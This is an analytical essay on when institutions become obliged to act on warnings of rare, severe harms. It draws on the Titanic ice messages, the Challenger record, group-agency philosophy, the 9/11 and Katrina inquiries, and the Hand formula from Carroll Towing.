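# Institutional responsibility for acting on ignored warnings of rare, severe risks

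## What a warning is, and what it can oblige an institution to do

An institution that receives a warning of a rare, severe harm may become obliged to act. Ethics, law and risk governance (the study of how organisations and states manage danger) all deal with when that obligation begins, how much it demands and who bears it. These questions usually come up after a disaster, once an official inquiry has found that somebody gave warning. Scientists' warnings about artificial intelligence now raise them before a disaster.

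The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Account of Ship's Journey across the Atlantic* lists five wireless messages about ice that reached the liner Titanic on Sunday 14 April 1912. Captain Smith acknowledged two, from the steamers Caronia and Baltic. A wireless operator testified that he took a third, from the Californian, to the bridge that evening. The other two apparently never left the wireless room. One of them, from the Mesaba, reported "much heavy pack ice and great number large icebergs" close to the Titanic's position. It arrived at 9.40 p.m., and the operator, who was busy with passengers' telegrams, probably put it aside. The captain and three of his officers nevertheless knew that they were entering a region of ice. They told the lookouts to watch for it but did not slow down. The ship struck an iceberg at 11.40 p.m. Lord Mersey (1912), in *Report on the Loss of the "Titanic."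 (s.s.)*, put the number of dead at 1,490 and attributed the collision to excessive speed.

### Warnings, forecasts, signals and worries

A warning is a message telling someone able to respond that a stated kind of harm may occur unless something is done. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) finds that such messages contain a varying mix of claims about what is happening, why it matters to the recipient, and what the recipient should do. Senders often leave some of these out. The Caronia's warning to the Titanic gave only the position of the ice, a date and the sender's compliments, because any navigator could work out why the ice mattered and what to do about it.

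A forecaster states how probable an event is and need not ask anyone to act. A raw signal is an observation that nobody has yet turned into a message for the people at risk. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) want scholars to distinguish such signs and indications from actual warnings. One of the five messages that reached the Titanic, from the German steamer Amerika, reported two large icebergs. It was a private message for the Hydrographic Office in Washington that the Titanic's operators were only supposed to relay, so strictly it was not a warning to the Titanic. Lord Mersey still held that it should in the ordinary course have gone to the bridge, because it affected navigation. People who handle signals for an institution can therefore have a duty to turn one into a warning.

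A general worry does not state a kind of harm, but a broad message can still be a warning. Intelligence analysts distinguish tactical warning, which concerns a specific incident, from strategic warning. Jack Davis's *Strategic Warning* describes the second kind as addressing dangers in broader terms so that officials can decide how well to prepare. Recipients can use both. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, drew a sharper line in a 2002 speech quoted in Bill Durodié's *Do Warnings Work?*. He distinguished specific intelligence about terrorism from "a general warning", and argued that acting on a general warning would do the terrorists' job for them.

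Intelligence agencies use "warning" to mean a mission and a mindset as well as a communication, and Proctor (2024) recommends defining it in all three ways. Only a communication has a recipient who could be obliged to act.

### Why trial and error fails

A rare, severe risk is a harm that is unlikely in any given year but would have very large or irreversible consequences. How likely a harm is in a given year depends partly on how often the hazardous activity is carried out. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, estimates about one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights, but with some 100,000 flights a day, the industry still has accidents to learn from each year. An institution that runs a hazardous activity only a few dozen times does not have a regular series of accidents to learn from.

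The space shuttle shows how little a clean safety record can prove. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster in January 1986. Its managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The chance of 24 successes in a row would have been above 99.9 per cent if the managers had met their aim, and about 79 per cent if the engineers were right. The clean record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', even though the engineers' figure was a thousand times higher.

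Liner captains had a longer record and drew the wrong lesson from it. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Action That Should Have Been Taken*, they had kept course and speed through ice regions on clear nights for a quarter of a century or more, trusting to a sharp lookout, and no casualties had resulted. "But unfortunately experience appeared to justify it," Lord Mersey wrote of the practice. When the first failure is the disaster, the lesson comes too late for the people who most needed it. Mersey remarked that Captain Smith "had not the experience which his own misfortune has afforded" to those he left behind.

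A novel technology may have no record, so Price advises decision makers to listen to experts, as far as they can identify them. Warnings about rare, severe risks matter in practice because they are among the few ways an institution can learn of the danger before it encounters it.

### Four steps between a danger and a response

For a danger to produce a response, four things have to happen:

1. Someone conceives of the harm.
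2. A message about it reaches a recipient, meaning an institution with some power to act.
3. The recipient credits the message, giving it the weight it deserves.
4. The recipient acts, taking the measures the message calls for.

An institution fails to imagine a harm when nobody in it conceives of that harm. It fails to credit a warning when it receives the warning but gives it too little weight, and it fails to act when it accepts a warning but does not take the measures the warning calls for. A warning can also fail to reach the people it was meant for. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, draw similar distinctions when they ask why governments ignore some warnings of war, disbelieve others and do not act on others still. The official inquiries into the September 11, 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina located the failure at different steps.

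The Titanic's officers knew they might meet icebergs. The messages from the Amerika and the Mesaba went astray, but those from the Caronia, the Baltic and the Californian got through. Charles Lightoller, the second officer, had no doubt that there was ice ahead, but he expected to see even a small berg at a mile and a half or two miles, in time to avoid it. Whether the officers believed the warnings depends on what the warnings meant. If they meant "there is ice ahead", the officers believed them and failed to act. If they meant "ice ahead endangers a ship at this speed", the officers never fully believed them. An inquiry that establishes only that an institution "knew" does not settle whether it doubted the danger or accepted it and failed to act. The remedies differ, since better evidence may persuade a doubter but will do little for someone already convinced. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani,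 2025) likewise rejects the habit of scoring each warning as a plain success or failure.

### Looking back and looking forward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who caused a harm and deserves blame for it, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what an agent can be expected to do to remedy a harm and prevent its recurrence. Before a disaster, the forward-looking question is what an institution that has been warned must do now.

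Lord Mersey found that Captain Smith of the Titanic could have stood well to the south or slowed down materially as night approached, and that he did neither. Mersey called this a very grievous mistake but declined to blame him, because other skilled men would have done the same. He added that the same conduct "would without doubt be negligence" in any similar case in the future, because every captain now had notice that keeping course and speed near ice was unsafe.

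The duty then became a rule. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Recommendations* asked steamship companies to instruct their captains that, when ice is reported in or near the track, the ship should go at moderate speed in the dark or alter course well clear of it. An international conference adopted the principle, according to a March 1914 newspaper report (Papers Past, *Safety at Sea*), and national statutes followed. In Ireland, a master who disregards the rule faces a fine of up to €5,000 under the *Merchant Shipping (Safety Convention) Act 1952* (Law Reform Commission text). Under such a rule, a master must slow down or turn once ice is reported, even if he or she doubts the report. Most legal duties to heed a warning leave much more to the recipient's judgment.

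### The duties a warning may create

From weakest to strongest, a warning may oblige its recipient to do any of the following:

- Record it, so that the people who make decisions will find it. Captain Smith gave the Baltic's message to Bruce Ismay, the managing director of the shipping line, who kept it until 7.15 p.m. Lord Mersey thought it should have gone up in the chart room at once, though he found that the delay had no effect on the navigation.
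- Answer it, so that the sender learns whether it arrived and what the recipient makes of it. Smith never acknowledged the Mesaba's message, a silence that Mersey noted in concluding that it had not reached him.
- Inquire, which means finding out whether the warning is sound. Lightoller reckoned that the ship would reach the ice at 9.30 p.m., while a junior officer thought about 11. Lightoller supposed that his colleague was working from some other message, and did not ask which.
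- Mitigate, by reducing the probability or the scale of the harm. Slowing down or steering south would have done this.
- Stop the activity until the danger has passed. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the shuttle's booster seals, argued for this on the eve of Challenger's last flight, when they judged it too cold to launch.

These duties are ordered by how much they disrupt the institution's plans. Recording and answering a warning take minutes, so an institution can owe both even when the warning turns out to be baseless. It also has a duty to inquire into a warning it doubts, because it has no grounds for dismissing one it has not looked into. Mitigating and stopping cause real losses if the warning is a false alarm, so they need a stronger case. Whether the case is strong enough depends on the probability and size of the harm, the standing of the source and the burden the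 measure imposes. An institution does not always have to take these steps in order. When mitigating is easier than inquiring, it is reasonable to mitigate first and inquire afterwards. For example, slowing the Titanic for a night would have been easier than establishing where the ice had drifted since the Caronia's report.

Durodié argues that whoever issues a warning shifts some responsibility onto recipients, who may not have asked for it and may suspect the sender of trying to deflect blame. This objection has force in the case he discusses, where governments warn their citizens. It applies less to an institution that runs the hazardous activity or has agreed to guard against it, because that institution had responsibilities before the warning arrived. Still, a sender who could compel costly precautions just by writing a letter would have a great deal of power, which is a reason to attach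 only light duties to the mere receipt of a warning.

### How an institution can know and owe

The Mesaba's ice warning lay in the Titanic's wireless room while the officers on the bridge watched for ice without it. Whether "the ship" or "the company" knew what the message said depends on whether an organisation can know anything. On one view, saying that a group believes something is only a way of describing what its members believe. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead, in *Group agency*, that companies, churches and states can be agents distinct from the people who make them up.

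*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) sets out the conditions for a group to bear responsibility. The group must first be an agent, meaning that it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its goals in light of those representations. A company with reporting lines, objectives and a decision-making board fits that description. The agent must also be able to make moral judgements and follow them, control its choices, and have the information needed to assess them "or at least reasonable access" to it. Reasonable access matters most for warnings. An organisation that leaves a message unread in one of its offices can still meet the information condition if an ordinary procedure would have carried the message to those in charge.

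Another reason to place the duty on the institution is that it outlasts its members' careers. A warning of a harm expected once in a century will still be relevant after everyone who first read it has gone. If only those people had a duty to respond, the duty would lapse as they retired.

List denies that a group's responsibility always reduces to that of its members. His main example is a court of three judges, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety board deciding whether to act on a warning. Suppose the board should act only if the source is reliable, the harm would be severe and the proposed measure would work.

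| | Reliable source? | Severe harm? | Measure works? | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's position depends on its voting procedure as well as its members' opinions. If it votes on the three questions separately and follows the majority answers to their conclusion, it acts, although no member thinks it should. A direct vote on whether to act leads it to do nothing, even though each premise for acting has majority support.

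Lars Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, objects that this treats the members as passive, when people on committees vote strategically. If the board is about to take a measure that member A thinks is useless, A can block it by voting "no" on whether the source is reliable. Moen argues that members who can steer the group's attitudes in this way control them, and are therefore responsible for what the group does.

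The objection is strong for a small board whose members can see the decision coming, but weaker where no one puts the warning to a vote. Staff who have never heard of a warning cannot steer the response to it. Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism official, described a data scientist who repeatedly told the credit company Equifax that it was vulnerable to hackers. Several people shared responsibility for acting, which Clarke called "diffusion of accountability" in a talk covered by MIT News in *Why we should welcome warnings*.

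Much of this dispute concerns blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that forward-looking responsibility is less controversial metaphysically. If Moen is right, the duties to record, answer and inquire still exist but fall on people in their roles. List himself allows that managers, directors and those who design an organisation may bear responsibility alongside it. He also proposes that the law license powerful organisations in high-stakes fields only if they have procedures that make them fit to answer for their actions. His test case is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost 200 lives. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List concludes that if the company really fell short of the conditions for responsibility,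 the authorities should never have let it run a ferry service.

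## Failing to imagine, failing to credit and failing to act

After al Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the attacks of September 11, 2001, the official inquiry concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans four years later. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a House of Representatives select committee, quoted the earlier conclusion but judged that Katrina was primarily a failure of initiative. The two phrases correspond roughly to failing to imagine a harm and failing to act on a warning of it. Neither inquiry named failing to credit a warning as the main failure, although much of the evidence in both reports points to it.

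### Four failures before September 11

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, names four kinds of failure: in imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

The commissioners used "failure of imagination" chiefly to mean that leaders had not seen how large the danger was. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush and their top advisers all told the commissioners that they had understood that bin Laden was a danger. Given the character and pace of both administrations' policies, the commissioners did not believe that these leaders had fully understood how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon.

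The policy failure was that officials kept to modest measures. The commissioners thought that al Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998 gave the government an opportunity to examine the threat as a whole, but the main policy agencies did not take it. Officials in both administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan, al Qaeda's sanctuary, as practically inconceivable. Neither president acted on the October 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole before September 11.

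The government also lacked the means to do much more. The FBI could not connect what its agents in the field knew to national priorities, and air defence planners considered hijacked aircraft only if they were coming from overseas. Management also failed to get information to the people who needed it. In January 2000 the CIA followed two future hijackers in Kuala Lumpur but lost them in Bangkok. No one told the FBI or the immigration service to look for them, and they landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. The commissioners compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient when no attending physician is in charge.

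These four categories describe which part of the government's work failed, not how far a warning got before it stopped. Bad management mostly keeps a warning from reaching its recipient, while missing capabilities mostly keep the recipient from acting on it. Policy is harder to place. The commissioners reasoned that, since both presidents were genuinely concerned about al Qaeda, direct intervention in Afghanistan must have seemed disproportionate to the threat. An official who finds a measure disproportionate may have underestimated the threat, or may have judged it correctly but been unwilling to accept what the measure would require.

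According to the 9/11 Commission, how harshly history judges the government's leaders depends on whether they failed to imagine the threat. The judgment would be harsh if they had understood both how grave the threat was and that their policies were unlikely to end it soon. The Commission found that they had not fully understood, which spares them the harshest judgment. But it inferred this partly from what they did, and leaders who believed in the danger but did little about it would have left much the same record.

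Other evidence supported the commissioners. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. The United States had put orders of magnitude less effort into countering them than into containing Serbia in the late 1990s. As far as the commissioners could tell, no polling organisation asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. So although many people had thought about the threat, few ranked it highly.

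### What officials had already imagined

The commissioners themselves wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined", and they supplied the evidence.

In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism coordinator, chaired a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards a target in Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Secret Service what they could do about it. The Pentagon's officials said they could scramble aircraft from Langley Air Force Base, but would need rules of engagement from the president and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear resolution. The officials described the obstacle as a lack of authority rather than disbelief in the threat.

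In early August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office for civil aviation security summarised the hijacking threat from bin Laden. Its analysts included a suicide hijacking among a few main scenarios but judged it unlikely, calling it "an option of last resort". They reasoned that hijackers who meant to die would have no chance to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, the imprisoned "Blind Sheikh", and other captives. They had some grounds for this reasoning, since eight months earlier the president's daily intelligence briefing had reported that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free those same prisoners. But nobody tested the premise that al Qaeda wanted to bargain. The 9/11 Commission thought that intelligence analysts could have helped clarify the matter, but the CIA wrote no assessments of possible hijacking scenarios, which might have corrected the FAA analysts'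 judgement.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) also developed exercises in which aircraft were used as weapons. In one proposal, a hijacked airliner would come from overseas and crash into the Pentagon. Planners put the idea aside early on, partly because it would distract from the exercise's main subject, a Korean war, and partly because they found it too unrealistic. Only the second reason implies that they doubted the danger, since planners who fully believed in it could still have worried about the distraction.

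The idea of using planes as weapons had also come up abroad. An Algerian group that hijacked an airliner in 1994 may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center two years earlier, told Philippine authorities that the two had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies received a report that some Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but nobody could corroborate it.

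Some specialists did fail to foresee the use of hijacked aircraft as weapons. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, a commission under Vice President Al Gore asked experts inside and outside government about weaknesses in aviation security. It concentrated on bombs aboard aircraft and mentioned neither suicide hijackings nor aircraft as weapons. Clarke later testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among many, amid tens or even hundreds of thousands of threat reports. Roberta Wohlstetter had observed of Pearl Harbor that the relevant signals are much easier to pick out after the event. The volume of reports explains why officials paid the idea little attention, but it counts against the claim that nobody had thought of it.

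Clarke also raised the broader question of how much al Qaeda mattered. In his first memo to Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, on 25 January 2001, he wrote that the government still needed a decision at the highest level on whether al Qaeda was "a first order threat". On 4 September he asked her, "Is al Qida a big deal?" One school of thought, he told Rice, implicitly treated the network as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. Another saw it as the leading edge of radical Islam. The commissioners found that no one had forced an open debate on this question before the attacks. Rice and her colleagues had received Clarke's warning but left the question undecided, and policy meanwhile stayed at a level that suited the view of al Qaeda as a nuisance.

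### The method that nobody applied

American intelligence agencies had spent the decades since Pearl Harbor working out how to anticipate a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission found four elements in nearly every version of the method, and found that no one had applied them to aircraft as weapons:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never worked through, from the terrorists' side, how they could use an aircraft as a weapon. The commissioners believed that this kind of "red team" analysis would soon have exposed the plotters' main difficulty, which was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die.
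2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities. If pilots are what the terrorists lack, then a suspect who takes flying lessons or tries to buy a flight simulator is an indicator. The centre drew up no such list.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible. In July 2001 an FBI report described potential terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Nobody had asked for information of this kind, and it had no effect on warning.
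4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange to get an earlier warning. The FAA reacted to specific, credible threats, but neither its experts nor the intelligence agencies analysed how to defend an aircraft against hijackers or a city against a hijacked aircraft.

Each step depends on the one before. Moussaoui's flying lessons could have alarmed officials only if someone had already worked out why a terrorist might learn to fly. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the methods for detecting surprise attacks did not fail but were "not really tried". The important exception was that analysts had studied al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

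Philip Zelikow, the Commission's executive director, later argued in *The Twilight War* (2011) that the real problem was the intelligence establishment's failure to apply its own best practices to the enemy everyone knew was most likely to attack. On this reading, "imagination" means a routine that someone should have been assigned to carry out, and one far-sighted official cannot make up for its absence. Clarke had worried about aircraft since at least 1996, but he attributed his awareness more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies, and he did not, or could not, get the government to work on its defences against suicide hijackers. Zelikow's version is easier to defend than the plain claim that officials lacked imagination, and it also concedes that they knew who the enemy was.

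### Was the verdict mistaken, or convenient?

Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the Counterterrorist Center, rejected the charge outright. Roger George's *In Defense of Irrelevance* (2011), a review of Pillar's book on intelligence and foreign policy, describes Pillar's view that intelligence officers identified the threat, focused their collection on it and reported it seriously years before the attacks. Pillar calls this "a model of how strategic warning ought to work". In a passage in Columbia University Press' *Paul Pillar on the Pretend Fix of U.S. Intelligence* (2011), he also accuses the Commission's staff of leaving out much of the agencies' relevant and accurate work.

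Considerable evidence supports Pillar. In 1995 the intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, recalled writing eight personal letters to Clinton and Bush about terrorism from 1998 onwards, according to Petersen (2017), in *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program*. If Pillar is right, it was not the analysts who failed but the officials who read their warnings, and who either did not credit them or did not act on them.

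But the agencies' strategic warning had gaps. Their six-page 1997 update of the 1995 estimate mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda, and they produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks. The Counterterrorist Center created a strategic assessment branch only in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on September 10. George points out that no policymaker had seen a need to request a new estimate either. He adds that Pillar, who was defending his own former office, says almost nothing about what its senior managers might have done differently.

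Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, disputed the finding with an argument that excuses nearly everyone. The blog post *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report* reprints the core of his 2004 review. Posner argued that it is almost impossible to take effective action against something that has never happened. The government knew that al Qaeda would attack again, but anyone who had proposed costly measures against terrorists who trained as pilots and crashed airliners into buildings would have seemed insane. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner anywhere since 1986. Months before the attacks, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency had written that the country had solved the problem of aircraft hijacking and bombing.

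Posner describes a failure to credit, in which the idea was available but people in authority would have found it too grotesque to pay for. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy* (2008), a review of his books, draws the distinction well, explaining that an event without precedent is hard to adopt as a serious hypothesis for organising the evidence. Posner's argument works better for expensive precautions than for cheap ones. The commissioners agreed that a costly change in NORAD's posture would have been hard to win support for, though they faulted NORAD for not reviewing the available intelligence and trying to make the case. But the changes they said a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested included cheap ones, such as expanding the no-fly lists and alerting aircrews to a kind of hijacking for which nobody had trained them.

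Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, raises a more general doubt. An article in E-International Relations about the repeated cycle of intelligence failure and reform cites his view that politics and psychology cause such failures more often than poor analysis or organisation does. "The best of intelligence systems will have big failures", he writes in a book that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed. If Betts is right, the September 11 attacks might have succeeded even if analysts had described the plot in advance, because busy leaders would still have had to put that description ahead of everything else they were dealing with. But even though some failures are inevitable, this one may not have been, and the commissioners' evidence about an unused method bears on that question.

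Other critics found the verdict convenient. William Raspberry (2004), in *Failures of the Sept. 11 Commission*, complained that the commissioners had avoided "any semblance of individual responsibility". Posner was suspicious of their insistence on a unanimous report because, as Petersen recounts, he thought a bipartisan panel could agree only if it appeared to blame the Clinton and Bush administrations equally. Pillar thought that Zelikow, who had written books with Rice, was protecting the Bush administration at the intelligence agencies' expense. "Imagination" is vague enough to allow complaints both that the verdict blamed nobody and that it blamed the wrong people, but neither complaint makes the verdict false.

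### The method and the scale

The best defence of the verdict is that officials imagined the method of attack but not its scale. Even Clarke, when he asked Rice on 4 September to picture the day after an attack, wrote of "hundreds" of dead Americans. Several months before the attacks, a former head of analysis at the Counterterrorist Center argued against redefining counter-terrorism around "catastrophic" terrorism, because most of the terrorism the country was likely to face would be of another kind. Commissioner John Lehman said that he and his colleagues were shocked, when they read the government's internal papers, at how far officials had failed to grasp the extent of the evil. Schmitt quotes this remark in *Truth to Power?* and takes the core of the finding to be that the government had not come to terms with how new and grave the threat was.

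Yet officials had also imagined mass death. According to the 1995 estimate, the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had meant to kill many people. Analysts had studied al Qaeda's interest in nuclear and biological weapons, and NORAD's planners had considered aircraft carrying weapons of mass destruction. Officials seem to have imagined exotic weapons killing many people and hijacked aircraft killing fewer, without connecting the two ideas. Anyone who took the report about the Libyans and the World Trade Center seriously could have made the connection from the size of the buildings.

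Whether an institution failed to imagine a harm depends largely on how specifically the harm is described. Before the September 11 attacks, somebody had conceived of a suicide hijacking, but perhaps nobody in the government had conceived of four at once, killing thousands. An institution can almost always plead a failure of imagination if it describes the harm in enough detail. A fairer rule is to treat harms as the same kind if they call for the same precautions. A hardened cockpit door keeps out a suicidal hijacker whether he would have killed fifty people or three thousand. By that rule, the government did imagine the attack. The scale of the harm still gives the defence real force, because leaders who expect hundreds of deaths will reasonably spend less on prevention than leaders who expect thousands.

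### Hurricane Katrina and the failure of initiative

Federal, state and local officials had planned for the flooding of New Orleans before it happened, in a July 2004 exercise built around a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. The Select Committee took the exercise as evidence that all levels of government recognised the danger of a catastrophic hurricane striking the city, but it found that officials had only partly implemented the lessons. The levees, which later became the subject of lawsuits, were not built for the most severe hurricanes.

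Meteorologists predicted the course of the real storm, Katrina, for five days with what the committee called startling accuracy. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, and the mayor of New Orleans, Ray Nagin, had adequate warning on Friday night, 56 hours before landfall, but did not order a mandatory evacuation until Sunday morning, 19 hours before landfall. Most people got out, and the committee thought the evacuation of the general population went relatively well. But it attributed deaths, thousands of dangerous rescues and horrible conditions in the city to the incomplete evacuation.

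Federal officials were slow too, and the committee found the response far too small for the need. On Saturday, two days before landfall, the National Weather Service predicted that a Category 4 or 5 hurricane would strike New Orleans, and President Bush declared a federal emergency. The committee held that the secretary of homeland security should by then have designated an Incident of National Significance and invoked the Catastrophic Incident Annex, a part of the national response plan under which federal agencies send help without waiting for a state to ask.

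Mike Ford, who owned three nursing homes in Plaquemines Parish, had the same forecasts and evacuated his patients before the storm. The committee credited this largely to his long working relationship with the parish's director of emergency preparedness. His success suggests that the forecasts were good enough to act on, though it does not prove that Nagin, who had a far larger job, could have emptied a whole city in time.

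The committee's evidence, like the Commission's, is more mixed than its headline suggests. The committee wrote that no one had anticipated the degree and scope of the destruction, "even though many could and should have". It also found that officials had failed to anticipate conditions in the city after landfall, which is a failure to imagine, and that the White House had discounted damage reports that proved accurate, which is a failure to credit. The committee argued that imagination and initiative are linked because both require good information, although it is hard to see what more information officials needed by Saturday to order an evacuation.

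Blanco and Nagin may have doubted the warning, or they may have believed it and hesitated. Evacuating a city is expensive and disruptive, and somebody who fully believed the forecast might still have delayed in the hope that the storm would turn. They may also have believed that a hurricane was coming but not that it would flood the city, much as the Titanic's officers believed there was ice ahead but not that they were in danger. This is less plausible after Hurricane Pam, at least for officials who took part, because the exercise was about what such a storm would do to New Orleans. "Failure of initiative" therefore fits the evacuation better than "failure of imagination" fits September 11.

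### Why the label matters

The diagnosis should determine the remedy, but after the attacks it did so only loosely. The main recommendations that Petersen lists are a national counterterrorism centre, a national intelligence director, a network for sharing information, stronger congressional oversight and a stronger FBI. These mostly address management and capabilities, and none is chiefly a cure for poor imagination. Posner similarly complained that the Commission had offered a structural solution to a managerial problem, when the sensible response was to change the managers. Pillar, in *Unintelligent Design* in The National Interest, noted that the proposal for a national intelligence director predated the attacks, so it could hardly be a response to what the investigation had uncovered. He thought the best-known lapses, over watch lists, came from officers who were swamped or did not use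 existing procedures diligently enough.

If an institution really has failed to imagine a harm, it needs people with the time and the duty to think up unfamiliar disasters, as a red team does. More of this work would have done little for New Orleans, where officials had already held the exercise. If the problem is disbelief, somebody has to bring the disagreement to a decision. The 9/11 Commission thought a new national estimate might have done this for the dispute Clarke described, by exposing it to Congress and a wider circle of officials. An institution that believes a warning and does nothing needs authority, money and deadlines settled in advance. The Pentagon officials at the Learjet exercise needed a way to get orders from the president within minutes, which a more vivid scenario would not have given them.

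Blame also generally increases with how far the warning got, because people who believed a warning and did nothing chose to risk the harm, which people who never imagined it could not have done. But an agency whose purpose is to foresee attacks deserves more blame for not imagining one than a hospital or a school would. A recipient who disbelieves a warning for a stated reason that others can check, as the FAA's analysts did, deserves less blame than one who gives no reason. Having other emergencies to deal with can also lessen the blame for failing to act. The commissioners noted that Clinton decided how to respond to the embassy bombings while his opponents were seeking his impeachment, in a period when he was also preparing for a possible war against Serbia.

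A recipient who had good reason to act on a warning and did not is at fault even if acting would not have prevented the disaster, though the fault is easier to forgive when it made no difference. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have stopped the September 11 attacks even if the government had adopted it at once. Tenet believed that putting the two hijackers on a watch list, and following up every other missed lead, would have delayed an attack without preventing it.

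### A test for telling the failures apart

Four questions, taken in order, will usually show which failure occurred:

1. What did someone write down, and when? A dated document shows that somebody had conceived of the harm, and how specifically. If a thorough search turns up nothing, the institution probably failed to imagine it.
2. Who received it? If the document never reached anyone able to respond, the message went astray, like the Mesaba's ice report on the Titanic, and the fault lies in delivery.
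3. What reason did the recipient give for setting it aside? "Unlikely" and "unrealistic" dispute the danger and point to a failure to credit. An appeal to cost, timing or lack of authority concedes the danger and points to a failure to act. A recipient who gave no reason has at least failed to answer the warning.
4. What did the recipient then do? Conduct is a check on the stated reason. As threat reports mounted in the spring of 2001, the government took precautions overseas while its domestic agencies never mobilised. This suggests that officials credited the danger abroad more than the danger at home.

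These questions are best asked of each recipient separately, because asking what "the government" knew rarely produces a usable answer. For instance, the director of central intelligence knew about the Moussaoui investigation weeks before the FBI's own assistant director for counter-terrorism did, and the FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until September 11.

| What someone wrote down | Who received it | Reason for setting it aside | What followed | Failure |
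|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learjet scenario, 1998 | Pentagon, FAA and Secret Service officials | No mechanism for getting the president's orders | No clear resolution | To act |
| Suicide hijacking scenario, August 1999 | FAA | Hijackers would want to bargain | No CIA study of hijacking scenarios | To credit |
| Clarke's memos, January and September 2001 | Rice | None; the question stayed open | No decision before the attacks | To answer, and probably to credit |
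| Briefing on Moussaoui, August 2001 | Director of central intelligence | None | No effect on warning | Uncertain |
| Hurricane Pam and the Katrina forecasts, 2004–05 | Federal, state and local officials | Not clear | Evacuation order 19 hours before landfall | Mostly to act |

The Moussaoui briefing is the hardest of these cases to classify. It was closer to a raw signal than a warning because it did not specify a kind of harm or include a request for action, though its heading, "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", looks like a warning in retrospect. Tenet therefore cannot have failed to credit a warning, since nobody had yet given him one. The fault lay with whoever should have turned the signal into a warning, but before September 2001 no one in the government had that job for threats to domestic targets.

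## How improbable a disaster must be before a warning may be set aside

Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration gave suicide hijacking little weight in 1999 because they thought it unlikely. Whether that was reason enough depends on how many people such a hijacking could kill and how much it would have cost to guard against one. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that will probably never happen. An institution can likewise have a duty to act on a warning that is probably wrong, if the harm would be severe and the precaution would cost little by comparison.

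### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944 six barges broke loose from a pier in Manhattan. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

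In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

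B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

Hand put no figures on any of the three, and he counted burdens other than money, remarking that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was crowded and crews were constantly shifting barges in wartime haste. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

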